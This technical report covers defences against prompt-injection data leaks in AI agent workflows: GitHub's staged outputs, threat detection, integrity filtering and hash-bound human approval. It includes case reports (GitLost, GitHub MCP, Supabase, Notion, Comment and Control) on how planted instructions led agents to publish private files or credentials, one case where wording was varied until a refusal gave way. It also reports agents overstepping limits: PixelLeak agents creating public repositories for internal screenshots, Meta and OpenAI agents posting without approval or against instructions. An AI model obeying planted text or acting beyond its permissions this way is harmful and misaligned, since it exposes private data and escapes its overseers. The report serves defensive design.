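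In the agent job, the model has read-only access to GitHub. To post a comment, it calls what looks like a posting tool, but the program behind the tool only checks that the request has the right fields and adds it to a file. The agent then receives a "success" message, although nothing has appeared on GitHub. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft dated 1 October, forbids giving the agent any credential with write permission during its run. GitHub also uses a proxy to add the model provider's key to the agent's calls and a separate gateway to hold the keys for the agent's other tools, so a hijacked agent that searches its own files should find none of these keys.

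After the agent exits, the file goes into GitHub's storage for job outputs, and a later job collects it. That job puts each request through these checks in a fixed order:

1. The request must have the fields and types of value defined for its kind of action.
2. The number of requests of each kind must not exceed the author's limit. If a workflow allows three new issues and the agent asks for five, GitHub rejects all five.
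3. A program cleans the text, removing malicious links, embedded commands and strings that look like credentials.
4. If the author has listed permitted web domains, the program replaces links to any others with a notice.
5. The destination must be the workflow's own repository or one that the author has named.
6. Any reference to an item that the agent asked to create in the same run must match a real item.

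A request that fails any of these checks never reaches GitHub's publishing interface. If it passes them all, the job makes the change using a credential with only the permissions that type of action needs. For example, a job that adds comments doesn't need permission to change code.

The checks limit how much a hijacked agent can do and where, but they have little effect on what it writes. The text of a new issue can be up to 65,000 characters long, which could carry about 427,000 bits by the earlier calculation for keyboard characters. GitHub rates its scan for credential-like strings as only moderately effective because unfamiliar formats get past it. A hospital's name has no special format, so a sentence containing it would pass every check on the list.

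An author who wants a narrower link can have the agent start a follow-up workflow that accepts only choices from a fixed list. At the release-notes company, the agent would choose from its menu of bug categories, and staff would write the bug descriptions.

The separation is weaker when an agent changes code. The specification's list of threats includes a program that holds a GitHub token and runs Git, the version-control tool, in folders where the agent can write. An agent under attack could leave misleading settings there. GitHub has the program check a list of folders from the compiler before searching for a folder itself, but acknowledges that the agent may still be able to redirect a permitted change to a different folder. Release notes need no code changes, so the company can leave code-changing actions switched off.

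### The threat-detection job

An automated reviewer examines the agent's output before any job with write permission starts. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes the reviewer as a separate job with no write permission and no access to the agent's session. It receives the buffered requests, any proposed code changes and the workflow's original instructions. By default, it uses the same AI engine as the agent, with a prompt about security.

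The reviewing model gives yes-or-no answers on prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code. If any answer is yes, the workflow fails and publishes nothing. GitHub's *Threat Detection* explains that the review job runs by default whenever a workflow can write, but the workflow's author can switch it off, add instructions or replace the model with conventional scanners.

The reviewer's default instructions tell it to look for keys, tokens and passwords, so to catch private text, the company would have to tell it to look for customers' names as well. The reviewer sees only the stored files, so it cannot open a ticket to find out whether the hospital's name was confidential. Planted text may also survive into the requests, where a model similar to the agent will read it.

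As first documented, a crash in the detection job also stopped publication. The project's later code includes a warning mode, in which the run continues with a caution that a person must review the output before any further automation. Anyone relying on the detection job to block publication should therefore check which mode is on.

### What goes out without human review

According to GitHub's reference page *Safe Outputs*, a workflow may publish content, update metadata or merge pull requests automatically, and its settings determine whether anyone reviews the result. This contradicts a report by the software news site InfoQ (2026) that changes remain subject to approval before the system applies them. An ordinary comment, a new issue or a changed release description can go from the agent to a public page after software checks alone. The release-notes company could use the built-in action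 for updating release descriptions, but nobody would read the notes before they were published.

Some text can go out even if the author never asked for it:

- If a workflow specifies no outputs, the compiler lets it create one issue per run, unless the author turns this off.
- When a run fails, GitHub by default opens an issue to report it. The report leaves out raw logs because they may contain secrets, but it can include a short explanation that the agent wrote, after software has removed recognisable secrets.
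- An optional memory feature stores the agent's notes in a comment on an issue or pull request. In a public repository, the agent's private notebook would be a public page.

All three matter for an agent that has read private tickets, because each counts as a public write in information flow theory.

GitHub's specification argues against making people approve everything, on the grounds that manual gates "create bottlenecks, defeating automation's purpose". It offers limits and filters instead, and acknowledges that the agent may still produce plausible but inappropriate content within those limits. To deal with that content, it proposes monitoring, anomaly detection and periodic review. These are reasonable for an unhelpful label, which somebody can remove the next day, but they come too late if the agent publishes a customer's name, because readers may already have copied it.

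The system has a preview setting, called staged mode, which shows the full text of each proposed change without making any of them. GitHub recommends it for testing new workflows. It is a poor substitute for approval, because to publish the changes the author has to turn the setting off and run the workflow again, and the agent may write something different the second time.

A real gate requires a custom publishing job attached to a protected environment, a GitHub feature that holds a job until a designated reviewer allows it to start. GitHub also lets administrators stop people from approving runs they triggered themselves. With this setup, the release-notes company can hold publication for approval, but the reviewer approves the job rather than the text. The company still has to show her the text and make sure the job posts that same text.

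### Limiting what the agent reads

GitHub also restricts what an agent can read. According to GitHub, an agent's GitHub tools can by default read the repository where the workflow runs and all public repositories. The workflow's author has to supply an additional token before the agent can read any other private repository. The agent can then read everything the token covers, unless the settings name particular repositories. A company that adds a token so that its agent can read the bug tracker should therefore name the tracker's repository in the settings.

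Integrity filtering removes content by author before the agent sees it. The levels, from most trusted to least, are:

| Level | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| Merged | Code and pull requests that the project has accepted |
| Approved | Text by owners, members and collaborators, and everything in a private repository |
| Unapproved | Text by outside contributors, including people contributing to the project for the first time |
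| None | Text by anyone else |

The workflow's author sets a minimum integrity level, and a gateway removes any content below it. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* makes the same objection to filtering by wording that Willison made to guardrail products. Rephrasing an instruction may get it past a filter that checks wording, but it doesn't change whether the person who wrote it is a member of the project.

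GitHub says the default minimum in public repositories is "approved". The release-notes agent would then receive no comments from ordinary users, which blocks the planted comment but also defeats the purpose of reading comments. Maintainers can admit individual items by attaching a chosen label or, if they enable the feature, by giving a comment a thumbs-up. They can also use labels and reactions to exclude items. A maintainer's reaction then serves as a small approval gate at the input, where the text is usually short and the reviewer does not have to know what is in the tracker.

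In the private tracker, the filter has the same gap as Meta's proposed author filter. Everything in a private repository counts as approved, including a stranger's email that support staff pasted into a ticket.

#### Labels on both sides

GitHub builds the filter on decentralised information flow control, which represents Denning's classes as sets of tags. Let S be the set of secrecy tags and I the set of integrity tags, for either the agent or the resource it wants to use. The rules are:

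- The agent may read if S(resource) ⊆ S(agent) and I(resource) ⊇ I(agent).
- The agent may write if S(resource) ⊇ S(agent) and I(resource) ⊆ I(agent).

The secrecy half of the second rule is "no write down" expressed in terms of sets. An agent cleared to read the tracker has the tag "tracker" and a public page has no tags, so the agent may not write to the page.

When GitHub Next described the filter, the system enforced only the integrity half. It tracked private data but did not stop the data from reaching an unauthorised destination. Under the October specification, private workflows may not send data to public places unless the author explicitly opts out. In strict mode, the compiler rejects the opt-out. Outside strict mode, the author gets a warning and can proceed.

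The drafting job is better run in the private tracker's repository, where the agent's output stays private unless the workflow's author names a public destination. In a public repository, output is public by default, which makes it easier to publish something by mistake. However, GitHub doesn't automatically apply a minimum integrity level to workflows in private repositories, so the company would have to set one before letting the agent read public comments.

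The specification extends the integrity levels to data that an agent saves for later runs, and gives each level its own branch of storage. A run that admits strangers' text can read notes from more trusted runs, but more trusted runs never load its notes. This prevents a hijacked session from leaving instructions for a clean one, a risk that worried readers of Meta's rule. GitHub calls the danger a Bell-LaPadula violation, but the rule GitHub enforces is Biba's, because it concerns trust rather than secrecy. The rule does not address private material in the notes.

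### Chrome's two sets of sites

In December 2025, Google's Chrome security team announced that, for each task, Chrome would divide the sites its browser agent can use into a read-only set and a read-and-write set. The agent can read content from sites in both sets, but it can click and type only on sites in the second. Chrome withholds everything else from the model. A separate component decides which sites the task requires. That component doesn't receive content from web pages, so instructions in a page can't reach it and get an attacker's site added.

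The division narrows the places where stolen data could go. But if someone asked the agent to copy closed tickets into release notes, the tracker would be in the readable set and the company's website in the writable one, so the division would not stop the agent from copying the hospital's name from one to the other. Google also asks the user to confirm consequential steps, such as making payments and sending messages. For release notes, that confirmation would be the only chance for anyone to catch the mistake.

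### Where the draft can wait

A staging channel should keep the text private, preserve it unchanged and leave its release to someone other than the agent. Common channels differ in how easily they do this:

| Channel | What releases the text | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts folder | A person presses "send" or "publish" | Permission to save drafts may include permission to send them |
| Pull request | A reviewer merges it | In a public repository, anyone can read it before the review |
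| Private chat channel with a release button | A person presses the button, and a separate program posts the text | The chat program may shorten the text or contact outside sites to fetch link previews |
| Outbox queue | A sending program collects entries marked as approved | Anyone who can edit an entry or its approval mark can publish |

Drafts folders are attractive for email because they are familiar and need almost no new software. However, the agent often works through the same account that sends the mail. Unless the service grants separate permissions for drafting and sending, the agent can send the draft without approval.

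Pull requests suit text that several people need to revise, since reviewers can compare versions line by line and merging can start the publishing job. The company has to keep the repository private, because an agent that opens a public pull request has already published its contents. An administrator should also enable the GitHub setting that cancels existing approvals when someone adds changes.

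A chat message works for getting a quick answer but is a poor way to show a long document, so it is better used as a notice that links to a private review page. An outbox queue takes more work to build, but it gives the company full control over what counts as approved. GitHub's buffered file is in effect an outbox that sends its contents once the automated checks pass.

### Pausing until someone answers

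A person may take hours to review a draft, so the workflow must be able to pause and later resume from the same point. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, a guidance page for agent designers, describes how to do this with Step Functions, a service that runs a workflow as a series of steps. At the approval step, the workflow creates a task token, a string that identifies the pause, and waits. It sends the token to an approval application, which shows the proposal to a reviewer. After the reviewer decides, the application returns the token to Step Functions with a message of success or failure, and the workflow continues or takes another path.

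The application holds the token needed to resume the workflow and returns it on the reviewer's behalf, so she never handles it. The agent must not have the token either, because it could then approve its own work.

AWS also describes two lighter methods for Amazon Bedrock Agents, its service for building agents. They differ in who carries out the action:

- Under *user confirmation*, the agent pauses before a particular function and sends the function's name and values to the application, which asks the user yes or no. After a yes, the agent's service runs the function.
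- Under *return of control*, the service hands the whole function call to the application. The application can ask a person, check the values, change them, refuse, or run the function itself.

Return of control fits publishing better, because the agent's service never needs the publishing credential. It also gives the application more ways to go wrong. For example, the application could change the text after the reviewer approves it and publish a version she didn't approve. The setting covers every function in a group, so the company should put posting in its own group if it doesn't want the application to handle ticket searches too.

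AWS recommends both methods when the person using the application is also the approver. It recommends the task token for a separate reviewer who may take a day to answer.

#### Which actions should pause

AWS warns that sending every action to a person "produces rubber-stamp approvals", and proposes sorting actions by risk. Under its scheme, reading needs no approval, minor changes need one reviewer, and external communications fall under the strictest rules, along with payments and deletions. A public page seems to belong in that last group, so AWS's scheme would require a person to review release notes, while GitHub's defaults would not.

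Ordinary program logic should classify actions as dangerous or routine. AWS advises against using a language model for this if it is exposed to the same untrusted content as the request, because planted text could cause it to label a dangerous action as routine.

Reviewers can also grant standing permission for repeated actions, but AWS says each grant should be recorded, revocable and tied to a specific command, form of input or resource. Permission to publish any release notes would be too broad, but permission to publish a list made up entirely of prewritten bug categories might be acceptable, because staff have already reviewed every sentence that could appear.

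### Tying the approval to the text

A task token identifies a paused step in the workflow, not the document under review, so it cannot ensure that the publishing job posts the exact text the reviewer approved. The proposed Agent libOS runtime binds each release to its payload and destination. A cryptographic hash is a simple way to do the same in other systems.

The hash function SHA-256 turns any file into a 256-bit number. The same file always gives the same number, and changing a single letter gives a different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same number. The approval application can therefore record a file's number, and the publishing job can recompute it later to check that the file has not changed.

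GitHub's specification uses a hash in this way to detect changes to a workflow's settings between compilation and execution. For an approval, the hash has to cover everything that affects what readers will see:

h = SHA-256(action, destination, text, attachments)

The program should store these values as separate labelled fields before hashing them. If it joined them end to end, different combinations of destination and text could produce the same string. For an image, it should hash the file itself, because an image at an outside web address can change after the review.

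The gate then works as follows:

1. An ordinary program makes every automatic change to the draft, such as removing links and adding a footer.
2. The program stores the result where the agent cannot write, computes h, and gives the request an identifier and an expiry time.
3. The review page displays the stored copy and its destination, including the real addresses behind links and any text that would be invisible on the finished page.
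4. If the reviewer approves, the application records h, her name and the time under the request's identifier.
5. The publishing job fetches the stored copy and recomputes the hash. It posts only if the result equals the approved h, the request hasn't expired, and nobody has used the approval before.

Cleaning has to come before human review. In GitHub's design, the program that cleans text and adds footers runs after the threat-detection job. If a company put its human reviewer where that job is, the published text would differ from the text she read. Most of the changes would be harmless, but a hash check fails on any change.

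Any edit, including the reviewer's own, produces a new h and cancels the old approval. When the reviewer corrects a sentence, the program should save the new version, clean it again, show her the result and ask for approval again. This adds a click but prevents unreviewed text from getting in through a correction.

The publishing job should mark an approval as used before it posts. A crash between the two steps then leaves the notes unpublished, and somebody has to request approval again. If the job posted first, a crash could cause it to publish the notes twice.

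#### When nobody answers

Without a time limit, a forgotten request could wait for weeks and go out after the facts have changed. Step Functions lets the designer set a timeout and choose what happens when it expires. AWS suggests notifying a second reviewer or a manager, or falling back to a safe default, usually blocking the action. With Bedrock's confirmation methods, the application that requests confirmation has to enforce the limit.

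A workflow should never publish a draft without explicit approval. If it publishes after a day without objection, staff can still object but their approval is no longer required, and even the riskiest drafts could go out while they are on holiday.

#### What the reviewer can look up

AWS recommends saving the full background to a decision, including the data sources, the agent's reasoning and the likely consequences, before notifying anyone. It also recommends putting the main points at the top. For release notes, this would let the reviewer open the ticket behind each line and see that the hospital had reported the crash in confidence.

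That background is also private and needs the same protection as the tracker. When reviewers answer by email, AWS allows a temporary web link to the file. Anyone with the link can open the file until the link expires, so a forwarded email could leak more than the draft would have. A review page that requires staff to log in is safer.

### The release notes as three jobs

The release-notes company can combine these designs by giving drafting, review and publication to separate jobs:

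| | Draft | Review | Publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| What runs | An agent | Ordinary programs and a person | An ordinary program |
| May read | Tickets that staff selected for this version, and public comments that staff endorsed | The draft and the tickets behind it | The approved text and its approval record |
| May write | The staging folder | The final text and the approval record | The release-notes page and a private log |
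| Network access | The model provider | The company's internal systems | The company's website |
| Publishing credential | No | No | Yes |
| Output | Draft notes, with a ticket number for each line | Final text, destination, hash, expiry time and decision | The public page |

GitHub's firewall lets workflow authors allow access to chosen outside domains, which coding agents need to download software. The drafting job doesn't need this access, and a hijacked agent might send ticket text to any permitted site.

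Suppose the agent's draft names the hospital again. The review job's scan for passwords and keys finds nothing, but a second program compares the draft with the company's customer list and highlights the sentence. This check takes little compute and does not depend on a model's judgment, but it would miss a description such as "a large children's hospital in the north". The ticket numbers help the reviewer look for such descriptions, but the agent supplied them, so she cannot assume that each line came only from the ticket beside it.

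She removes the hospital's name. The program stores the new text, computes a new hash and shows her the page again. She approves it, and the publishing job confirms that the text matches and posts it. If staff reopen one of the tickets before the text is posted, the company can have the review job cancel the request, following Agent libOS's check on source versions.

If a planted comment gets past the staff who endorse comments, it may still affect the wording of the draft. The agent cannot open tickets outside the selected list or post anything itself, so the attacker can obtain only details from those tickets, and only if the reviewer lets them through. Those tickets may still contain a lot of valuable information. The company can reduce what is exposed by having a program remove customers' names and log excerpts before the agent reads the tickets, which would also have prevented the hospital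 mistake.

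## Case reports: leaks from workflows that could both read and publish

In July 2026, the company Noma Security showed that a stranger could get a GitHub Agentic Workflow to copy a file from a private repository into a public comment. This happened even though the workflow was divided as GitHub recommends, with an agent that had no permission to write to GitHub and a separate job that posted the comment for it. Other published cases involve a support ticket, a web search and thousands of screenshots, and some had no attacker.

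### GitLost

Noma named the leak GitLost. In *GitLost*, Sasi Levi describes a workflow that answered issues, the posts in which users report bugs or ask for changes. When someone assigned an issue, the workflow read its title and body and replied with a comment. It could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. Organisations grant this kind of access so that an agent can draw on related projects when it answers.

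The attack had four steps:

1. The researchers opened an issue in a public repository. It looked like a sales executive's request after a customer meeting, but it also asked for files from several repositories.
2. GitHub's automation assigned the issue, which started the workflow.
3. The agent fetched the README, a project's introductory file, from one public and one private repository. According to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026), the issue also named a third repository, which had no README to take.
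4. The agent requested a comment containing both files, and the workflow posted it on the public issue.

A real attacker would have needed no password, code or access to anything private. The agent used access that the workflow's author had given it, and the answer appeared as a comment under the attacker's question without anyone approving it first.

The model at first refused the planted instruction, but Noma tried variations until a small change in wording worked. Willison sees the same weakness in guardrail products.

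#### Why the staging didn't help

MCP Directory's *GitLost* adds that even the connector the agent used to read GitHub was in read-only mode. But a comment quoting a README can pass every check on GitHub's list. It has the right fields, is only one comment, and need not contain a malicious link or anything resembling a password. It goes to the issue that started the workflow, where the author wanted replies.

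GitHub's automated reviewer might have detected the planted instruction, but its scan for leaked secrets would have found little, because a README is usually ordinary prose. To see that the comment was a leak, a reviewer would have had to know that one of the two files came from a private repository.

Removing the agent's write permission still limited the damage, because the planted issue could not make the agent delete code or change the project's settings. But the workflow's author had deliberately given it a way to post publicly. Since those posts could include anything in the agent's context, removing write permission does not by itself keep private data from being published.

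Under Denning's rules, the agent's context became private when the agent opened the private README, so the public comment should have failed. The version of GitHub's filter that GitHub Next described tracked private data but did not block its release. The workflow separated the agent from the publishing job, but nothing between them checked where the text had come from.

The simplest fix would have been to withhold the token for private repositories. The agent might still have obeyed the stranger, but it would have found only files the stranger could already read.

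If the workflow needed private context to do its job, the author could have narrowed its output instead, for example to one of eight labels. Each issue could then leak at most 3 bits, so copying an arbitrary README of 2,000 characters would take almost 4,400 issues. Ordinary prose compresses well, which might reduce this to around a thousand, but the maintainers would presumably notice that many issues too. The drawback is that users would get a label instead of an answer.

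### Was it a misconfiguration?

Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) attributes the leak to a workflow with too many permissions and a guardrail that failed, rather than a lack of defences. GitHub's documentation supports the point about permissions. By default, an agent cannot access other private repositories, so someone had to give the GitLost agent that access. This requires a personal access token, a key that a user creates, and GitHub's *Using at Scale in Organizations* points workflow authors to a setting that narrows the access.

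In an interview with SC Media for *'GitLost' prompt injection leaks private repos via GitHub Agentic Workflows*, Levi describes the danger as a mismatch between what an agent has permission to access and where its inputs come from. Broad read access may be harmless in a workflow that only employees can address, and answering public issues may be harmless in a workflow that can read only public code. Combining the two creates a workflow that can publish private files, perhaps without its author changing any setting that looks dangerous.

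Misconfiguration was the cause, but the product deserves some of the blame. GitHub documents reading across repositories as a supported use, and answering issues is an obvious job for an agent. GitHub's compiler already sets what each stage of a workflow may read and write, so it has much of the information it would need to reject a token that can read private repositories in a workflow that comments in public. A warning during compilation would help more than advice to grant minimal permissions, because the workflow's author may believe the permissions are already minimal for the task.

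#### GitHub's response

Noma told GitHub about the problem first and published with the company's knowledge. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that GitHub did not respond to The Register, another technology news site. Noma had proposed a documentation note warning teams about sharing keys between repositories, but GitHub had not added it when The Next Web published its story. A documentation note is an unusual remedy for what Noma called a critical vulnerability. It makes more sense for a dangerous configuration than for a bug, which suggests that Noma is closer to the misconfiguration view than its announcement implies.

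SC Media reports that in February 2026 GitHub fixed a related flaw in Codespaces, its online programming environment, where text planted in public issues had caused GitHub's Copilot assistant to leak access tokens.

GitHub doesn't appear to have changed any default in response to GitLost, but several changes around that time affect the same risk. On 11 June, a few weeks before Noma published, GitHub's *Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token* (2026) announced that workflows could run on the token built into GitHub Actions. GitHub presented this as a way to avoid managing long-lived keys. The change also gives workflow authors one less reason to store a powerful token, but they can still add one to let the agent read other private repositories.

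On the same day, GitHub (2026) listed the integrity filter among the safeguards in Agentic Workflows when it opened the product to public preview. By default, the filter removes outsiders' text in public repositories, so it should hide a stranger's issue from the agent. But Noma demonstrated the attack on its own repositories, and if the account that opened the issue belonged to the project, the filter would have treated its text as approved. The demonstration therefore leaves some doubt about how the default filter would treat a real outsider. However, an agent that answers strangers has to read their text, so the workflow's author would probably have lowered the setting anyway.

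The specification that GitHub published in October comes closer to a remedy because it bans sending data from private workflows to public places. But a rule about workflows in private repositories may not cover the GitLost workflow, which ran in a public repository and brought private data into it.

*GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* (Rojas, 2026) dates the full release to 28 October, when GitHub offered the tool for every repository on its main site. The protections still depend on each workflow author's choices. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that they do not cover workflows with direct write permission or custom jobs. The second exception matters to the release-notes company because its approval gate needs a custom publishing job, and the company would have to build its own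 checks on format, length and destination into that job.

### How much one success proves

Noma sells protection for AI agents, so it benefits when such attacks look alarming. It also chose the configuration and kept adjusting the attack. The leak was still real, and one successful run is enough to show that the design allows such leaks.

The published run is not enough to estimate a risk, because it would look the same whether Noma had failed three times beforehand or three hundred. No one has counted the workflows with similar access that answer public issues every day without leaking either, so a company can't work out how likely its own workflow is to fail.

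Most public cases are demonstrations by security firms, which have little reason to report when nothing leaked. Unnoticed leaks are also missing, and some kinds are easier to notice than others. A stolen file posted in a public comment stays there for anyone to find, but one sent in a web request may leave a trace only in a log that nobody reads. Case reports are therefore a poor guide to which routes are most common. They are much better for checking a design, because each one gives a complete path from private data to an outsider, and designers can check whether their own workflow has it.

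### Other routes for planted instructions

#### GitHub's connector

GitLost followed a known path. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* describes a May 2025 demonstration by Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner, researchers at the security firm Invariant Labs. They targeted GitHub's official server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. The server connects a user's agent to her GitHub account. An attacker files an issue in one of the user's public repositories. When she asks her agent to look through the open issues, it reads her private repositories and, according to BeyondMachines, puts what it finds into a pull request in the public one.

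The pull request, normally a place to stage changes for review, leaked the private data because anyone could read the request before a maintainer decided whether to merge it.

At an earlier stage, the program running the agent could ask the user to approve each tool call, but Invariant pointed out that many users chose to allow calls permanently. A narrower credential would have protected even those users, because an agent confined to the public repository for that session would have had nothing private to copy. BeyondMachines recommends limiting which repositories the agent can access.

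GitLost followed the same path 14 months later, from a public issue through private repositories to a public page. By then, GitHub had built a system that took the write credential away from the agent but still accepted a reply from the agent.

#### A support ticket at Supabase

A database can also be a public channel. In mid-2025, the security firm General Analysis demonstrated how to steal data through the MCP server of Supabase, a database hosting company. In its example, a developer uses a coding agent with full access to a database that holds both customers' support tickets and private access tokens. An attacker submits a ticket containing instructions for the agent. When the developer asks for the latest tickets, the agent follows those instructions, reads the tokens and posts them in a reply that the attacker can see.

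The agent could write only to a database, but the support site displayed part of that database to customers. A designer who sorts tools by name would probably classify the database tool as internal.

Read-only access would have stopped the theft by preventing the agent from adding the reply. It made no difference in GitLost, where a separate job wrote the comment. Workflow authors who switch it on therefore still have to look for other ways data could get out.

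#### A web search from Notion

In September 2025, soon after the note-taking company Notion introduced agents, the security firm CodeIntegrity demonstrated a leak through the agent's web search tool. A user gave the agent a PDF containing instructions in invisible text. The agent collected client details from the user's private pages and put them into a web address. When it passed that address to the search tool, the request sent the details to a server the attacker controlled.

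The company with the release notes could make the same mistake by having a careful reviewer check what the agent posts while leaving web search open. The reviewer would never see the stolen text, because the agent would already have sent it out in a request that looked like research. To prevent its leak, Notion would have needed to cut off its agent's web access before the agent opened private pages, as in Meta's one-way switch.

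#### Comment and Control

The security researcher Aonan Guan and colleagues published *Comment and Control* in April 2026. They attacked three coding agents, made by Anthropic, Google and GitHub, that ran in GitHub Actions. They planted text in pull request titles, issues and comments, all of which outsiders can write on a public project. The agents took credentials from the environment they were running in and published them on GitHub.

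The attacker used GitHub both to send instructions and to collect the results, as in GitLost. A firewall that blocks unfamiliar websites does little to prevent this, because the agent needs GitHub to do its job.

Keeping the credentials where the agent could not read them would have stopped these thefts. GitHub Agentic Workflows uses a proxy to do this for the model provider's key. But this protects only the keys, because a proxy cannot hide the contents of a private file that the agent has to read to do its work.

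### Leaks without an attacker

#### PixelLeak

On 29 September 2026, Glow's *PixelLeak* reported that coding agents had published more than 13,000 internal images in over 900 GitHub repositories. Glow, which sells security for employees' devices, traced the images to developers at more than 300 organisations. This is the largest case in the public record, and it involved no planted instructions.

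Developers asked agents to change how some software looked and prove that the change worked. Reviewers needed screenshots from before and after. GitHub let people attach images to a pull request in a web browser, but the agents used a command-line program that couldn't do this. Some agents created a public repository, uploaded the screenshots there and linked to them.

Glow reproduced this with Claude Code, running Anthropic's Opus 5 model, on a version of Minesweeper. The agent worked out that reviewers would not see images stored in the private repository. It also took the task to mean that it should add no extra files there. It created a new public repository to meet both requirements. Its explanation discussed how to display the images but not who else could see them.

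The screenshots from one manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees showed a utility company's billing records, and those from a financial services firm showed a withdrawal screen for a named client. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, describes how the method spread at a software vendor. Within a week, more than a dozen agents there had saved it as a skill, a stored set of instructions for later tasks, and they went on to upload over a thousand screenshots and recordings. A new session could load the skill and repeat the mistake even if it began with an empty context.

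Meta's Rule of Two would have allowed these agents to run without supervision. They read private material and could write to the outside, but a task like the one in Glow's test needs no untrusted content. Scanners that search text for passwords would have missed one in a screenshot unless they could also read images.

The workflows included human review, and the screenshots were meant to help a colleague review the change. But the agent had to publish the images before the reviewer could see them, because the staging channel could not hold them. With a private place to put images, the agents would have had no reason to post them elsewhere. Mynavi News' *AIエージェントがスクショ1万3000枚を公開リポジトリにアップロード* (2026) reports that GitHub added one on 1 September, with a command-line option, which coding agents can also use, for attaching files. It does not work on GitHub Enterprise Server, the version that companies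 host themselves.

A stricter remedy would be to give each agent a token that covers only the repository it is working on. In 93% of Glow's cases, the images were in a repository that an employee had created under their own username. The agent could use the developer's personal account, which the company's security team was not checking. With the narrower token, it could not have created a public repository and would have had to report that it could not attach the images.

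Glow's figures show that this mistake was widespread, but they do not give a rate, because nobody knows how many agents met the same obstacle and told the developer instead. Mynavi News notes that Glow did not publish how it found or counted the images, or say whether any outsider had downloaded them.

#### An unapproved answer at Meta

In March 2026, the technology news site The Information reported an incident at Meta in which an engineer asked an agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer to the forum without asking the engineer first. The advice was wrong, and by following it the colleague exposed a large amount of company and user data for about two hours to employees who had no permission to see it.

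The data was exposed because a colleague followed the advice in the agent's post. The post did not contain the data, so a scan for confidential text would have let it through. The engineer had expected to see the answer before it was posted, but nothing in the system enforced this. If the agent had lacked permission to post, its answer would have gone only to the engineer, who might have spotted the error. He might also have approved it, since the advice was evidently plausible enough for a colleague to follow.

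OpenAI reported in July 2026 that one of its own models had posted to public GitHub against its instructions.

### The paths compared

The table's last column gives the smallest change that would have blocked each path as the reports describe it. An attacker might then have found another.

| Case | Private source | Untrusted source | Public channel | Gate | Change that would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
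| GitLost | File in a private repository | Public issue | Comment on the issue | Automated checks | No token for private repositories |
| GitHub MCP | User's private repositories | Public issue | Pull request in a public repository | Approval of each call, which users could switch off | Access to the public repository only |
| Supabase | Access tokens in a database | Support ticket | Reply that the customer could read | No separate review of the reply | Read-only database access |
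| Notion | Client details in private pages | PDF file | Web address passed to the search tool | No review of the search | No web access after opening private pages |
| Comment and Control | Credentials in the agent's environment | Pull requests, issues and comments | GitHub itself | Automated filters at most | Credentials kept out of the agent's reach |
| PixelLeak | Screenshots of internal software | None needed | Public repository, usually in a developer's own account | Code review, after the upload | Token limited to the working repository |
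| Meta forum post | Analysis meant for one engineer | None reported | Internal forum with a wider audience | Approval expected but not enforced | No permission to post |

Every change in the last column takes something away from the agent, and none requires a person or a model to recognise a leak. Human approval could also have blocked several of these leaks, but only at the right point. GitLost needed approval before the comment appeared, with a note that one of the files was private. Notion needed it before the search, and PixelLeak before the upload. A company that looked only at its official posting tool would have put the approval step in the wrong place for both Notion and PixelLeak.

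## Attack experiments: what separation prevents and what it costs in finished work

Each fix in the case reports took something away from the agent. Researchers have tested how well this works by running the same attacks on agents with and without separation. In one comparison, moving the email-sending tool to a second agent reduced successful attacks from 649 to two. The strictest designs stopped every attack in their tests, but agents usually finished less ordinary work where researchers measured it. Nearly all of these experiments count wrong actions caused by planted text, so they provide much less evidence about private details in text that the workflow was supposed to publish.

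### A reader and a sender

*Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (Cheng and Tsao, 2026) tested privilege separation on OpenClaw, an open-source platform for agents with many tools. The attacks came from LLMail-Inject, a Microsoft challenge in which participants wrote emails to hijack an assistant. The user asks the assistant only to summarise emails, so an attack succeeds if the assistant sends an unauthorised message.

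The challenge had collected 461,640 attempts, including 22,899 distinct ones that succeeded in its first phase. Cheng and Tsao ran these 22,899 against a single agent using gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, with no added protection. The agent resisted 97.2% of them. The other 649 succeeded and became the test set for three other designs.

The main design divides the work between two agents. The reader reads the raw emails, and its only tool stores a summary. The actor can fetch that summary and send email, but it never reads the original emails. In the full version, the reader must fill in a form with fields for the sender, subject, summary and action items.

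Two of the 649 attacks (0.31%) succeeded against two agents using free-text summaries, and none succeeded against two agents using the form. Cheng and Tsao also tried the form with a single agent that kept the sending tool, and 92 attacks (14.18%) succeeded. This single-agent design was weakest against attempts to steal a budget figure, where 49 of 173 attacks succeeded. Both two-agent designs stopped all 173.

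The split works partly because the platform gives the reader no way to send email, whatever an email tells it to do. But planted content still appeared in 63.7% of the summaries in the full design. Cheng and Tsao detected it with a program that searched for email addresses, fragments of tool calls and common injection phrases, and recorded matches without blocking them. The measure is rough, since an address can be harmless and a paraphrased instruction may match nothing. Still, the actor apparently received remnants of many attacks and did not act on them. Cheng and Tsao describe the defence as independent of the model's behaviour. This is true of the reader, but the defence still depends on how the actor responds to planted content that reaches it.

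### How much the zero proves

The participants wrote these attacks against older models in a single-agent assistant, not to survive a summary and then persuade a second agent. An attacker who knew about the form could try to put an instruction in one of its fields, and Cheng and Tsao acknowledge that this would weaken their defence if it worked.

The single agent scored 100% because the test set contained only attacks that had already worked against it. The paper reports no second run of that agent on the 649 attacks. A model's answers can vary between runs, so some attacks may have succeeded by luck, and a rerun might have scored well below 100%. If only half had worked again, the two-agent design would have reduced about 325 successes to two, which is still a large effect. The form alone would have reduced them to 92, a much smaller benefit than a reduction from 649.

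The difference between two successes and none may also be due to chance. If the true success rate were two in 649, another 649 attempts would produce no successes about one time in seven.

Cheng and Tsao did not test the two-agent designs on the 22,250 attacks that the single agent had resisted. They scaled their result to the full set and reported an attack success rate of 0.009%, which assumes that all of those attacks would fail again. They also did not measure whether the two agents could still do useful work, so an actor that never sent anything would also have scored zero.

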